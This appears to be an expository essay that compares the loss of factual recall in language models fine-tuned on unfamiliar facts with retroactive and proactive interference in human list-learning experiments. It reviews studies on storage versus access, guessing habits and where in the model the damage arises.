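# Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts damage a language model's recall the way interference damages human recall?

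## Storage, access and interference

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text, usually with a much smaller set of examples. It can teach the model new facts, but it can also stop the model from recalling facts it learned earlier. Psychologists study a similar effect in people, called interference, in which learning one thing makes another harder to remember. In both cases, researchers want to know whether the old fact is no longer stored or is stored but can't be recalled.

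A model might answer "Italy" when asked which country Milan is in, but answer "Greece" after it is fine-tuned on thousands of sentences about invented towns, many of them in Greece. None of the sentences mentions Milan. This example is hypothetical, but recall of known facts does fall after this kind of fine-tuning. The training may have erased the link between Milan and Italy, or it may have left the link intact but made another answer more likely. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. A lost fact has to be taught again, while a better question might retrieve a fact that is still stored.

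### How psychologists define interference

The usual experiment on people uses pairs of words or syllables. A person learns to answer B on seeing A, and later learns to answer C on seeing the same A. Interference is retroactive if learning C makes B harder to recall, and proactive if having learned B makes C harder to learn or recall. MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, credits Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker with naming the retroactive kind in 1900. They had people study pairs of nonsense syllables. They then gave one group a second list to study or landscape paintings to describe, and left the other group unoccupied until the test. The unoccupied group remembered more.

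In the standard notation, the letter before the dash is the cue and the letter after it is the answer. MacLeod lists several designs, three of which matter most here.

| Design | What changes in the second list | The same design with towns |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C | old cues, new answers | Milan–Italy, then Milan–Greece |
| A–B, C–D | new cues, new answers | Milan–Italy, then Tarnessa (invented)–Greece |
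| A–B, C–B | new cues, old answers | Milan–Italy, then Tarnessa–Italy |

People forget some of the B answers anyway, so the experimenter needs a control group. If that group learns only A–B, the A–C group's deficit includes any harm from learning more material of any kind. A control group that learns C–D after A–B suffers that general harm too, so the remaining deficit comes from giving an old cue a second answer. To measure proactive interference, the experimenter tests C instead, and the control group skips the first list or learns an unrelated one.

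### Stored but out of reach

Even in a well-controlled experiment, a drop in recall does not show whether the memory is gone or the person just can't retrieve it. The experiment psychologists usually cite for this distinction did not use a second list. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) asked why a person who has just heard a long list can repeat only part of it. They called a word available if memory still holds it, and accessible if the person can produce it under the conditions of the test. Plainer terms for availability and accessibility are storage and access.

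They played tape-recorded lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the records of 929 of them. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words, and each category's name came just before its words. One list included cow and rat under "four-footed animals", bomb and cannon under "weapons", and treason and theft under "crimes". The students knew they had to remember the words, not the category names, but did not know what kind of test to expect. Half of each class then got a booklet of blank numbered lines, and the other half got one with the category names printed above the blanks.

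Up to that moment the two halves had heard the same words in the same room, so on average they must have stored the same amount. Any difference in their scores had to come from access. With 48 words from 48 categories, students with the category names recalled about 35 words, and students without them about 16. The difference shrank when the words fell into fewer categories. For 24 words in six categories of four, the averages were 15.1 and 13.4, and for 12 words in three categories there was no reliable difference. Tulving and Pearlstone found the reason by counting categories and words separately. Once students had recalled one word from a category, they recalled as many of its other words without the printed name as with it (2.32 words per category in both conditions, averaged over the lists with more than one word per category). The names helped students recall words from categories they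 would otherwise have missed, and with only three categories few students missed any.

Guessing seems to explain little of the advantage students got from seeing the category names, although someone who reads "weapons" could write "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the 24-word list, which showed the smallest reliable advantage. Students with the names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others, counting both right and wrong answers. Based on how often people name the listed words when they free-associate to a category, guessing would have made about 0.16 of those extra words correct, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words. On the 48-category list, one guess per category at the highest average hit rate Tulving and Pearlstone report would have added fewer than four correct words, compared with an actual gain of nearly twenty.

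The students who had started with blank lines then took a second test with the category names, and recalled more words on every list except the shortest one with three categories. They had not heard the words again between the tests, so they had stored at least some of the words they left out the first time.

Even with the names, students missed about 13 of the 48 words. Those words may have faded, or they may have needed a better cue, and Tulving and Pearlstone said that their results did not rule out real loss. If a student recalls a word under a new cue, the word must have been in memory, but failure under every cue tried so far doesn't show whether the word is gone. Their experiment also covered only forgetting within a few minutes of hearing the words once. Separate experiments showed that cues can restore recall after interference from a second list.

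Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) take a much stronger view of human memory in *Key-value memory in the brain*. They hold that failed retrieval accounts for most forgetting, and that there is no decisive evidence that people ever permanently lose what they have stored. But it is hard to see what would count as decisive evidence, since someone who can't recall a memory after a hundred cues might still recall it after another.

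*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests storage and access separately in language models. It says a model "encodes" a fact if the model can supply it when given the text that preceded it in the original Wikipedia article, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. A model "knows" the fact only if it can answer all of four questions about it, which differ in wording and in direction (for example, asking for the author of a book and then for the book by that author). Passing any of these items requires a correct answer in more than half of the model's gradable attempts. By design, one passed item is enough to establish storage, and one failed question is enough to rule out reliable access. This follows the logic of the 1966 work and has the same weakness. The storage test is itself a cue, though a generous one, so a model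 that fails it could still have the fact stored somewhere.

### How a language model produces a fact

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe pretraining as practice at this task on an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Much text is hard to predict without facts. A model that gives a high probability to "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has in some sense learned who wrote the book, and whatever it has learned is in the weights, not in a separate file of facts. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights in much the same way, using new text.

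A language model also answers questions by prediction. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and a mark showing that an answer should follow, the model might give the highest probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is added to the text, to "Darwin".

Before it has probabilities, the model has a raw score for each candidate token, called a logit. A formula known as softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

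$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A useful measure is therefore the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival. The model's top answer is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative, no matter how far below zero it falls.

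Some invented numbers show how much a wrong answer can conceal. Suppose that Italy, Greece and France are the only candidates for Milan's country.

| | Italy | Greece | France | Margin | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9 | 6 | 5 | +3 | 94% |
| After, if Greece rises | 9 | 10 | 5 | −1 | 27% |
| After, if Italy falls | 5 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 21% |

The model answers "Greece" by the same margin in both of the lower rows, so scoring its answers as right or wrong would not distinguish them. In the middle row, Italy is still far above France, so the model still associates Milan with Italy in particular. In the bottom row, Italy has no advantage over France.

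Many researchers picture a fact in a model as a key that retrieves a value. Gershman and colleagues compare this to a book with an index, where the index entry is used to find the page that holds the content. In a model, keys and values are both vectors, or lists of numbers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) applied the idea to feed-forward layers, which recur throughout these models. On that account, each key responds to some pattern in the input, and its value raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow the pattern.

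Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed a key-value account of how the model recalls facts. They divide a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (the city it is in) and an object (Seattle). As the model reads the end of the subject's name, its internal state in a middle layer serves as the key. The layer's weights turn that key into a value carrying properties of the subject, and later layers move this information to the position where the answer must appear.

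The simplest memory of this kind is a single grid of weights. Storing a pair adds the product of its key $k$ and value $v$ to the grid. Presenting a query $q$ then returns a blend of everything in it,

$$\hat{v} = \sum_n (q \cdot k_n)\, v_n$$

where $q \cdot k_n$ measures how similar the query is to the $n$th key. Suppose the grid holds Milan's key with the value for Italy, and training adds thousands of invented towns. A query about Milan still returns Italy's value at full strength. It also returns a little of each new town's value, in proportion to the overlap between that town's key and Milan's, and thousands of small contributions toward Greece could outweigh one large contribution toward Italy. In that case the fact would be in storage and out of reach.

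Gershman and colleagues extend this to layers trained in the ordinary way, whose output equals a sum over everything in their training. They conclude that such layers never forget, which is too strong as a claim about storage because the grid of weights keeps only the running total. Two opposite entries under the same key cancel and leave no trace. Ordinary training also corrects errors, so teaching an old key a new answer tends to subtract the old one. Meng and colleagues edit a model to place the Space Needle in Paris by requiring a layer to return a new value for an old key. After the edit, that layer no longer returns the old value for that key, though the old fact may survive in other layers.

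The single key is also a simplification. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines how a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some parts of the model respond to the Colosseum and raise the logits of Italy, Rome and other things connected with it. Others respond to "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, whatever the subject. Italy gets the highest logit because both groups raise it, and often neither would be enough alone. So a change in how the model handles questions about countries could make it answer wrongly about Milan, even if everything specific to Milan stayed intact.

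### Two differences from human memory

Answering a question does not change a model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the model's temporary internal activity. Human recall, however, is itself a kind of learning. MacLeod describes experiments in which people who had studied several categories of words did worse on whichever categories were tested later, and one explanation is that retrieving some items changes what memory holds. Tulving and Pearlstone declined to analyse their second test in detail because they could not assume that the first had left storage unchanged. A researcher can ask a model about Milan in a thousand ways without this problem, using a fresh prompt each time, and can put the same questions to a copy saved before the fine-tuning.

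The material also differs. The classic human experiment gives an old cue a new answer, and the edit to the Space Needle closely resembles this. Fine-tuning data is usually about subjects that are new to the model. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses invented people who were randomly assigned real companies, cities, countries and languages. In the psychologists' notation, this is closer to A–B, C–D, or to A–B, C–B when the model already uses the answers. A psychologist would often treat C–D learning as the control and subtract any harm it did. In the Milan example, that harm is what needs explaining, so the right comparison is with the model before fine-tuning. A second country for Milan can't be the explanation, because no sentence in the new data gave it one. The damage has to come through something Milan shares with the invented towns,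 such as similar keys or the common form of the question.

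## What learning unknown facts does to the facts a model knew

By 2023 several researchers suspected that fine-tuning a language model on facts it did not know would make its other answers less reliable. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a lecture that year that such training teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by measuring how often a fine-tuned model got facts wrong that it had known before. They called all these errors hallucinations, whether the model had lost the fact or still held it, and left that distinction to later work.

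### Sorting facts by how reliably the model recalls them

The model was a pretrained-only version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a 2023 Google model. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short-answer questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", made from entries in the Wikidata database.

A model's answers vary with the prompt and with chance, so a single wrong answer would not show that it lacked a fact. Gekhman and colleagues therefore asked every question under ten different prompts, each opening with four solved questions of the same kind. Under each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always took the most probable next token, and 16 more answers generated by choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probability, with extra weight on the likelier ones. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four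 categories, a scheme they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

| Category | What the model answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right under all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but at least one random answer right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
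| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The boundaries between these categories are rough. A model that names 160 occupations for Scott McGrew may guess "journalist" by luck, and a fact could be in the weights even if the model doesn't produce it in 170 attempts. As a check, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other questions and then asked about facts in the unknown category. It got at most 3.2% of them right, so such training rarely brings these facts out, whether or not the model holds some trace of them.

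### The damage comes late in training

Each fine-tuning set had 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of facts, such as a person's birthplace or a musician's record label. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts from none to all and kept the mix of question types the same. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each set for 50 epochs (complete passes through the data), by which time it answered every training question correctly. The test questions were about other subjects, so the training data never gave a second answer to a test question.

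The larger the share of unknown facts, the lower the model's accuracy on the test questions, and the gap widened with longer training. Part of the reason could have been that a set with more unknown facts has fewer known ones for the model to benefit from. So Gekhman and colleagues also deleted the unknown facts from each set and trained on what was left. After 50 epochs, these models were more accurate than the ones trained on the full sets, so the unknown facts had reduced accuracy.

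Stopping training early avoided this damage. Gekhman and colleagues found that the model scored best on a separate set of questions between the fifth and tenth epochs. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them. It had seen all the facts several times, but it answered most of the known training questions correctly and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The model already assigns a fair amount of probability to the answer to a known question, so small adjustments are enough to make it give that answer in the required form. For an unknown question, the model has no link yet from the subject to the answer, and building one takes many more passes through the data.

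To put a number on the relationship, Gekhman and colleagues measured after each epoch how many known and unknown training questions the model answered correctly. They then fitted a linear formula for its test accuracy, in percent:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set. By this formula, a model that has learned only known facts should score 44.2%, and one that has learned only unknown facts should score 28.6%. Both figures are low because about a third of the test questions were about facts the model never knew. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). But the model learns unknown facts late in every run, so the formula alone can't separate the effect of learning them from the effect of training for longer. In the runs without unknown facts, accuracy hardly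 fell between the early stopping point and epoch 50, so longer training alone did little damage there.

Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds that were included. Learning where places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. The coefficients for these seven kinds were also smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0.

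Averages over the whole test set don't show how much accuracy changed on secure facts. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time and scored each category of test question separately. The table gives accuracy at the early stopping point and after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | Highly known test facts | Maybe known | Weakly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 9.0% → 8.5% |
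| Maybe known | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 12.1% → 12.9% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% | 8.6% → 17.2% |
| Unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 6.5% → 12.2% |

Training only on unknown facts lowered the model's accuracy by about 40 points on facts it had previously given under every prompt. Over the same period, its accuracy on weakly known facts rose from 6.5% to 12.2%. A general loss of stored facts would not produce that gain. The gain is easier to explain if training changed which of several candidate answers the model ranked first. That would mostly hurt recall of facts that had ranked first and occasionally help recall of those that had not.

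### The same damage in a controlled repeat

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. The known facts taught the model the question-and-answer format without teaching it anything new. To measure the damage, they tested the model's accuracy on other highly known facts that they had kept out of the training data.

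In the first epoch or two, the model learned the format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%, levelling off once the model had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%. So neither fine-tuning itself nor practice at the format harmed the model's recall of these facts.

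The results differed for facts the model knew less securely. On held-out facts in the maybe known category, accuracy dropped from about 64% to 43% with the mixed training data, but only to about 60% with known facts alone. The pattern reversed for weakly known facts, where accuracy started at 15–17%, stayed near 14% with the mixed data, and fell to 4–5% when the model trained only on highly known facts. So a model can get worse at recalling weakly known facts without learning anything new.

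### Losses that come before the learning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, controlled exactly what their model knew by training it from scratch on invented biographies. Each of 64,000 people had a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city, and the wording of the biographies varied. The model had only 44 million weights. The researchers scored it on the probability it gave to the correct details when reading a biography in new wording.

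On people outside its training data, the model did worse than an ideal model would if it knew only how common each detail was. It put high probability on particular wrong details instead of spreading probability across the possible details according to how common they were. This overconfidence appeared at the same time as the model's knowledge of the people in its training data, though the model remained less confident about people it hadn't trained on than about those it had.

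Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within about a hundred weight updates, performance on the old people collapsed, although the model had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data, which is called replay, reduced the final loss and helped performance recover, but it did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people from the original training data did not cause this damage. In one run, it raised accuracy from about 50% to nearly 70% on 120,000 people the model had learned poorly.

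The order was reversed in the question-answering experiments, where recall of known facts failed as the model learned unknown ones. The number of updates does not explain the difference. PaLM 2-S trained in batches of 128 questions, so it had made roughly 240 to 480 updates by the early stopping point. Even the copy trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly at that point. But the experiments also differ in model size, update size and the form of the text, and any of these could matter.

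The choice of measure may explain part of the gap. Zucchet and colleagues rely mainly on the loss, which rises steeply when a model puts high probability on a wrong answer. They point out that the model still got some details about the old people right when its loss was almost as high as that of the ideal model that knows no individuals. Performance on the old people also sometimes improved later in training without any replay, which would be strange if the early collapse had erased everything.

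### Which facts survive

Including a known fact in the fine-tuning data seems to protect it best. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, on codes from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of biology in which "nucleus" has the code GO:0005634. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. Before training, the model knew the codes for 43 of 800 terms, 22 of them among the 400 in the training data and 21 among the 400 withheld.

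Over 20 epochs, the model got 24 of the 43 codes wrong at least once. In a given epoch, a trained term that was still correct was about 90% less likely to turn wrong than a withheld one (hazard ratio 0.10). This estimate is imprecise because there were so few terms, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 97% less likely. The count of 24 includes terms the model got wrong in one epoch and right again in the next, so it may overstate lasting loss.

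Known facts in the training data can also protect other known facts of the same kind, to a degree. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B further pretraining on invented people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of these people, but for one attribute, such as the major, they used questions about people who weren't in its earlier training data. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for known people outside the fine-tuning data. Accuracy also fell somewhat on the other three attributes and on real-world questions.

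When they replaced only some of the questions about majors with questions about unknown people, accuracy declined gradually, then dropped sharply once those made up most of the questions. When they deleted the remaining known people from the questions about majors, even a few unknown people severely reduced accuracy. The total amount of new information therefore matters less than whether the model keeps training on the same kind of question about people it knows. Such training protects recall only partly. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, half of the training questions were about known facts of the same kinds as the held-out ones, yet recall of the held-out facts still declined.

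### Where in the model the damage arises

A language model has attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, as well as feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, freezing one type of layer at a time so that training could change only the other.

| Weights that training could change | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
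|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers reproduced both the learning and the damage almost exactly. Training only the attention layers taught the model the format and spared the held-out facts, but the model learned almost none of the unknown facts, so this result doesn't establish that changes to attention are harmless. When Kaplan and colleagues trained just part of each feed-forward layer, the results fell in between, with the model learning 24% of the unknown facts and keeping 88% of the held-out ones. The damage seems to depend more on how much the model learns than on which weights are trained. Results from two larger models are consistent with this. Training all of the attention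 weights in those models did not prevent the damage, and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single component of the attention layers to avoid it.

Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning on unknown facts disrupts a model's attention. Zucchet and colleagues found that how strongly their model attended to a person's name when supplying a detail about that person barely changed during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the rapid loss of known facts in a small network with no attention layers, and concluded that new facts corrupt the associations in the feed-forward layers. Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts weakened attention to the name, and that the model made more errors as this attention weakened. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored the attention and removed much of the damage. A model that attends too little to the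 name could fail to retrieve a fact that it still stores. But attention and accuracy may also have changed together for some other reason, and training on known facts could repair both.

### What the wrong answers look like

When a model has lost an answer, its errors follow the fine-tuning data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In both versions, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first version, but were split between B and C in the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first version drifted toward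 an even spread, and those of the model trained on the second drifted toward half B and half C.

Kang and colleagues argue that a model which can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its errors by learning which answers are common among them. It then gives this "blind guess" when a test question is also unfamiliar. The guess need not be false. When Kang and colleagues labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels regardless of familiarity, how often the model gave the reply no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

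A model can also give newly learned answers where they make no sense. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) added one odd text at a time to a model's training data and then looked for the text's key word in unrelated contexts. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. Sun and colleagues tested 1,320 texts, which shared 12 key words from four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods). The effect was much weaker across themes, so the model was far less likely to say "vermilion" when asked about a country or a job.

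Sun and colleagues could predict the size of the effect before any training. The lower the probability the model gave the key word in its original text, the more the word intruded afterwards, and there was little intrusion when that probability was above about one in a thousand. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the most intrusive texts to make the key word more probable, the effect fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two. This suggests that low probability is a cause of the intrusion as well as a predictor of it, although the researchers could not explain how.

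Their score compares the key word's probability after training with its probability before. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand gets a very high score, but the model would still almost never give it as the answer. The score also doesn't measure the old answer's probability, so in the Milan example it would show that "Greece" had become more likely but not whether "Italy" had become less likely.

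### Has the model only learned to guess?

These findings suggest that the model may not lose any facts. Fine-tuning on unknown facts trains it to answer every question, even when it has no way to know the answer. It may therefore learn to produce answer-like text without drawing on what it knows, and then do the same on questions it could have answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because the damage spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data. A habit of guessing could easily spread that far, but it is less obvious why learning where a village is should erase the model's knowledge of who founded a company.

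Kang and colleagues found that models learn such a habit, but only for unfamiliar questions. Their models still answered most familiar ones correctly. The guessing account also requires the habit to override answers that the model used to give under every prompt, and Kang and colleagues did not find that.

Gekhman and colleagues came closer to a direct test. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". With the original answers, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the new labels it was 61.8% at both points, as expected if practice at guessing caused the damage. However, the 61.8% covers only the questions the model answered, and the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6% between those points. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell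 from about 36.3% to 34.4%, so the new labels reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The new labels also changed two things at once, because a model that learns to reply "I don't know" neither practises guessing nor learns new facts.

The layer-freezing experiment counts against the guessing account. Two models trained on the same 8,000 unknown questions and answers, but one could change all its layers and the other only its attention layers. If being made to answer were enough to teach a harmful habit, both models should have become worse at recalling held-out facts, yet the attention-only model barely did. The habit might form only as a model succeeds in fitting the answers, which could explain that result. But Kaplan and colleagues also found that facts about invented places with realistic names did far more damage than equally many facts about random codes, although the model had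 no basis for answering either. Guessing may well contribute to the damage, but it does not explain this difference.

### Larger models and ordinary training data

Most of these models are small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where held-out accuracy ended 11–12 points lower than in runs that used only known facts. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, the gap was about 18 points. Larger models may therefore be more robust, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Dang and colleagues also ran their key experiments on models of up to 32 billion weights, the largest size used in the experiments that isolate unknown facts.

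Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, studied training as developers actually do it, comparing nearly 30 models of up to 32 billion weights with the versions they were trained from. They counted a test question as forgotten if the earlier version got it right and the later one got it wrong, and they corrected the totals for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, though higher for questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models tended to forget less. But the training data mixed known facts, unknown facts and new skills, so the results do not show how much of the forgetting came from unknown facts. Harmon and colleagues also caution that a model may fail to produce a fact it still has. For instance, a model specialised in programming might follow its answer to a question about a US president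 with computer code, which made the answer hard to extract.

Ordinary fine-tuning can improve a model's recall before damaging it. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out known facts rose from about 82% to a peak of 86.9%, then fell to 79.5%. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the starting level, a net loss of about six facts on a test of 229 questions.

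## Interference in list-learning experiments, with people and with language models

Psychologists have argued since the 1930s about whether learning a new answer weakens the memory of the old one or only blocks recall of it. Most of their evidence comes from lists of paired words or syllables, because an experimenter can pair an old cue with a new answer and control how much people practise it. More recently, researchers have put similar lists into language models' prompts. The models make some of the same mistakes as people, even though processing a prompt doesn't change their weights.

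### Response competition and unlearning

In 1932 the psychologist John McGeoch argued that people forget because one cue can lead to several answers and retrieving one blocks the others, not simply because time passes. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Interference and Forgetting*, a friend who learns a woman's married name may then have trouble recalling her maiden name. Under McGeoch's explanation, known as response competition, the maiden name is still in memory, but retrieving the married name blocks it.

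If competition caused all the forgetting, people who failed to recall a first-list answer should often give the second-list answer by mistake. Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin examined these mistakes, called intrusions, in 1940. People learned a list, practised a similar second list for a varying number of trials, and then relearned the first. They had forgotten more of the first list when they had practised the second more. Intrusions from the second list rose with practice at first, but fell at high levels of practice while the forgetting continued.

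Melton and Irwin concluded that competition could not be the only cause, and proposed a second factor, unlearning. While people learn the second list, answers from the first list keep coming to mind, and these are now wrong. Each time, the link between the cue and the old answer weakens. Psychologists had seen something similar in animals, called extinction, in which an animal gradually stops making a learned response once it no longer earns a reward.

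Intrusions are an imperfect measure of competition, however, because competition could continue after intrusions decline. With enough practice, people may learn which answers belong to which list. They could then think of the second-list answer, recognise that it is wrong and say nothing, even though it still keeps them from recalling the right one. Slamecka and Neath, in the encyclopedia entry *Forgetting*, add that two equally strong answers may block each other, which would also leave the person silent.

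A second argument for unlearning came from comparing retroactive and proactive interference. MacLeod explains that competition alone should harm recall of both lists equally, whereas unlearning should harm only the first, making retroactive interference stronger. Melton and a colleague found this pattern in 1941, and McGeoch and Benton Underwood found a weaker version in 1943. But competition alone might also produce this pattern, because people learned the second list more recently and might recall it more easily.

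In a 1951 experiment that MacLeod describes, people recalled the first list better if they had learned the second in a different room. Competition can explain this, because the different rooms help people tell the lists apart. Unlearning can also explain it, because people in a new room may think of the old answers less often and so have fewer chances to unlearn them.

The two explanations match the two invented outcomes for Milan. If fine-tuning raises the logit of Greece and leaves Italy's alone, the new answer outcompetes the old one. If Italy's logit falls, the old answer has weakened, as it does in unlearning. Ordinary training does both to the question it is practising. For a single training example, the loss is $L = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$, and its slope with respect to the logit $z_j$ of answer $j$ is

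$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. Training moves each logit against this slope, so it pushes the correct answer up and pushes each wrong answer down in proportion to the probability the model gave it. An answer that comes readily to a model and is now wrong therefore gets the largest push downward, much as Melton and Irwin proposed for people.

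Fine-tuning on invented towns includes no questions about Milan. If the model initially predicts that Tarnessa is in Italy, training it to answer "Greece" lowers Italy's logit on the question about Tarnessa and affects the answer about Milan only indirectly. Unlearning in people, as Melton and Irwin described it, requires the old answer to come to mind and turn out to be wrong. Unlearning therefore explains editing an old fact better than it explains damage to facts absent from the new data.

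### Asking people for both answers

An experimenter who asks for only one answer can't easily tell the two explanations apart. In 1954 George Briggs showed people a first-list cue from time to time while they learned the second list, and asked for whichever answer came to mind first. First-list answers became rarer as practice on the second list continued. This could have happened because the old answers weakened, or because the new ones became stronger while the old ones kept their full strength.

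In 1959 Jean Barnes and Underwood removed the need to choose between the old and new answers. They stopped people at different points in learning the second list, showed them each cue and asked for both answers they had learned for it. MacLeod reports that as practice on the second list increased, people recalled more of the new answers and fewer of the old ones. If people had been leaving out the old answers only because the new ones came to mind first, they should have kept giving both.

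This result is the best evidence from the period that learning new answers affects old ones in some way besides the new answers coming to mind first. But competition is still possible when people are asked for both answers, because the new answer might keep coming to mind and block the old one, however much time they have. Edwin Martin examined this possibility in 1971 and found that recall of the two answers was independent, so people who remembered the new answer to a cue were no less likely to remember the old one. If each new answer blocked the old answer to the same cue, people should have recalled both less often than if recall were independent. The finding is not quite conclusive, because a memorable cue could help people recall both answers and so hide a modest amount of blocking.

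Even if the old associations did weaken, the experiment does not show that people had lost the old answers from memory. Barnes and Underwood themselves compared the decline to extinction, in which the tendency to give a response diminishes but the response is not forgotten. They also tested people only with the original cues, which people had just practised pairing with other answers. Those cues had become worse at bringing back the old answers, but a different cue might still have worked, as it did in later experiments on interference.

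Other findings suggest that much of the loss was not permanent. Some first-list answers become easier to recall after a delay, without further study, and people may suppress a whole list of old answers at once while they learn another. *Interference and Forgetting* argues that suppressed answers remain in memory because people can usually recognise them and quickly relearn them. These findings do not show that every missing answer was still in memory, but they do mean that a loss of recall that persists after competition for the response has been removed can still be a failure to retrieve answers that are still in memory.

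### Earlier lists and the newest one

Until the 1950s, psychologists mainly studied how new learning harms old memories. Underwood argued in 1957 that they had overlooked much of the harm that old learning does to new memories. Published estimates of how much people forget in a day varied widely, so he collected studies in which people learned a final list and tried to recall it 24 hours later. He then compared their recall with the number of lists they had learned before it.

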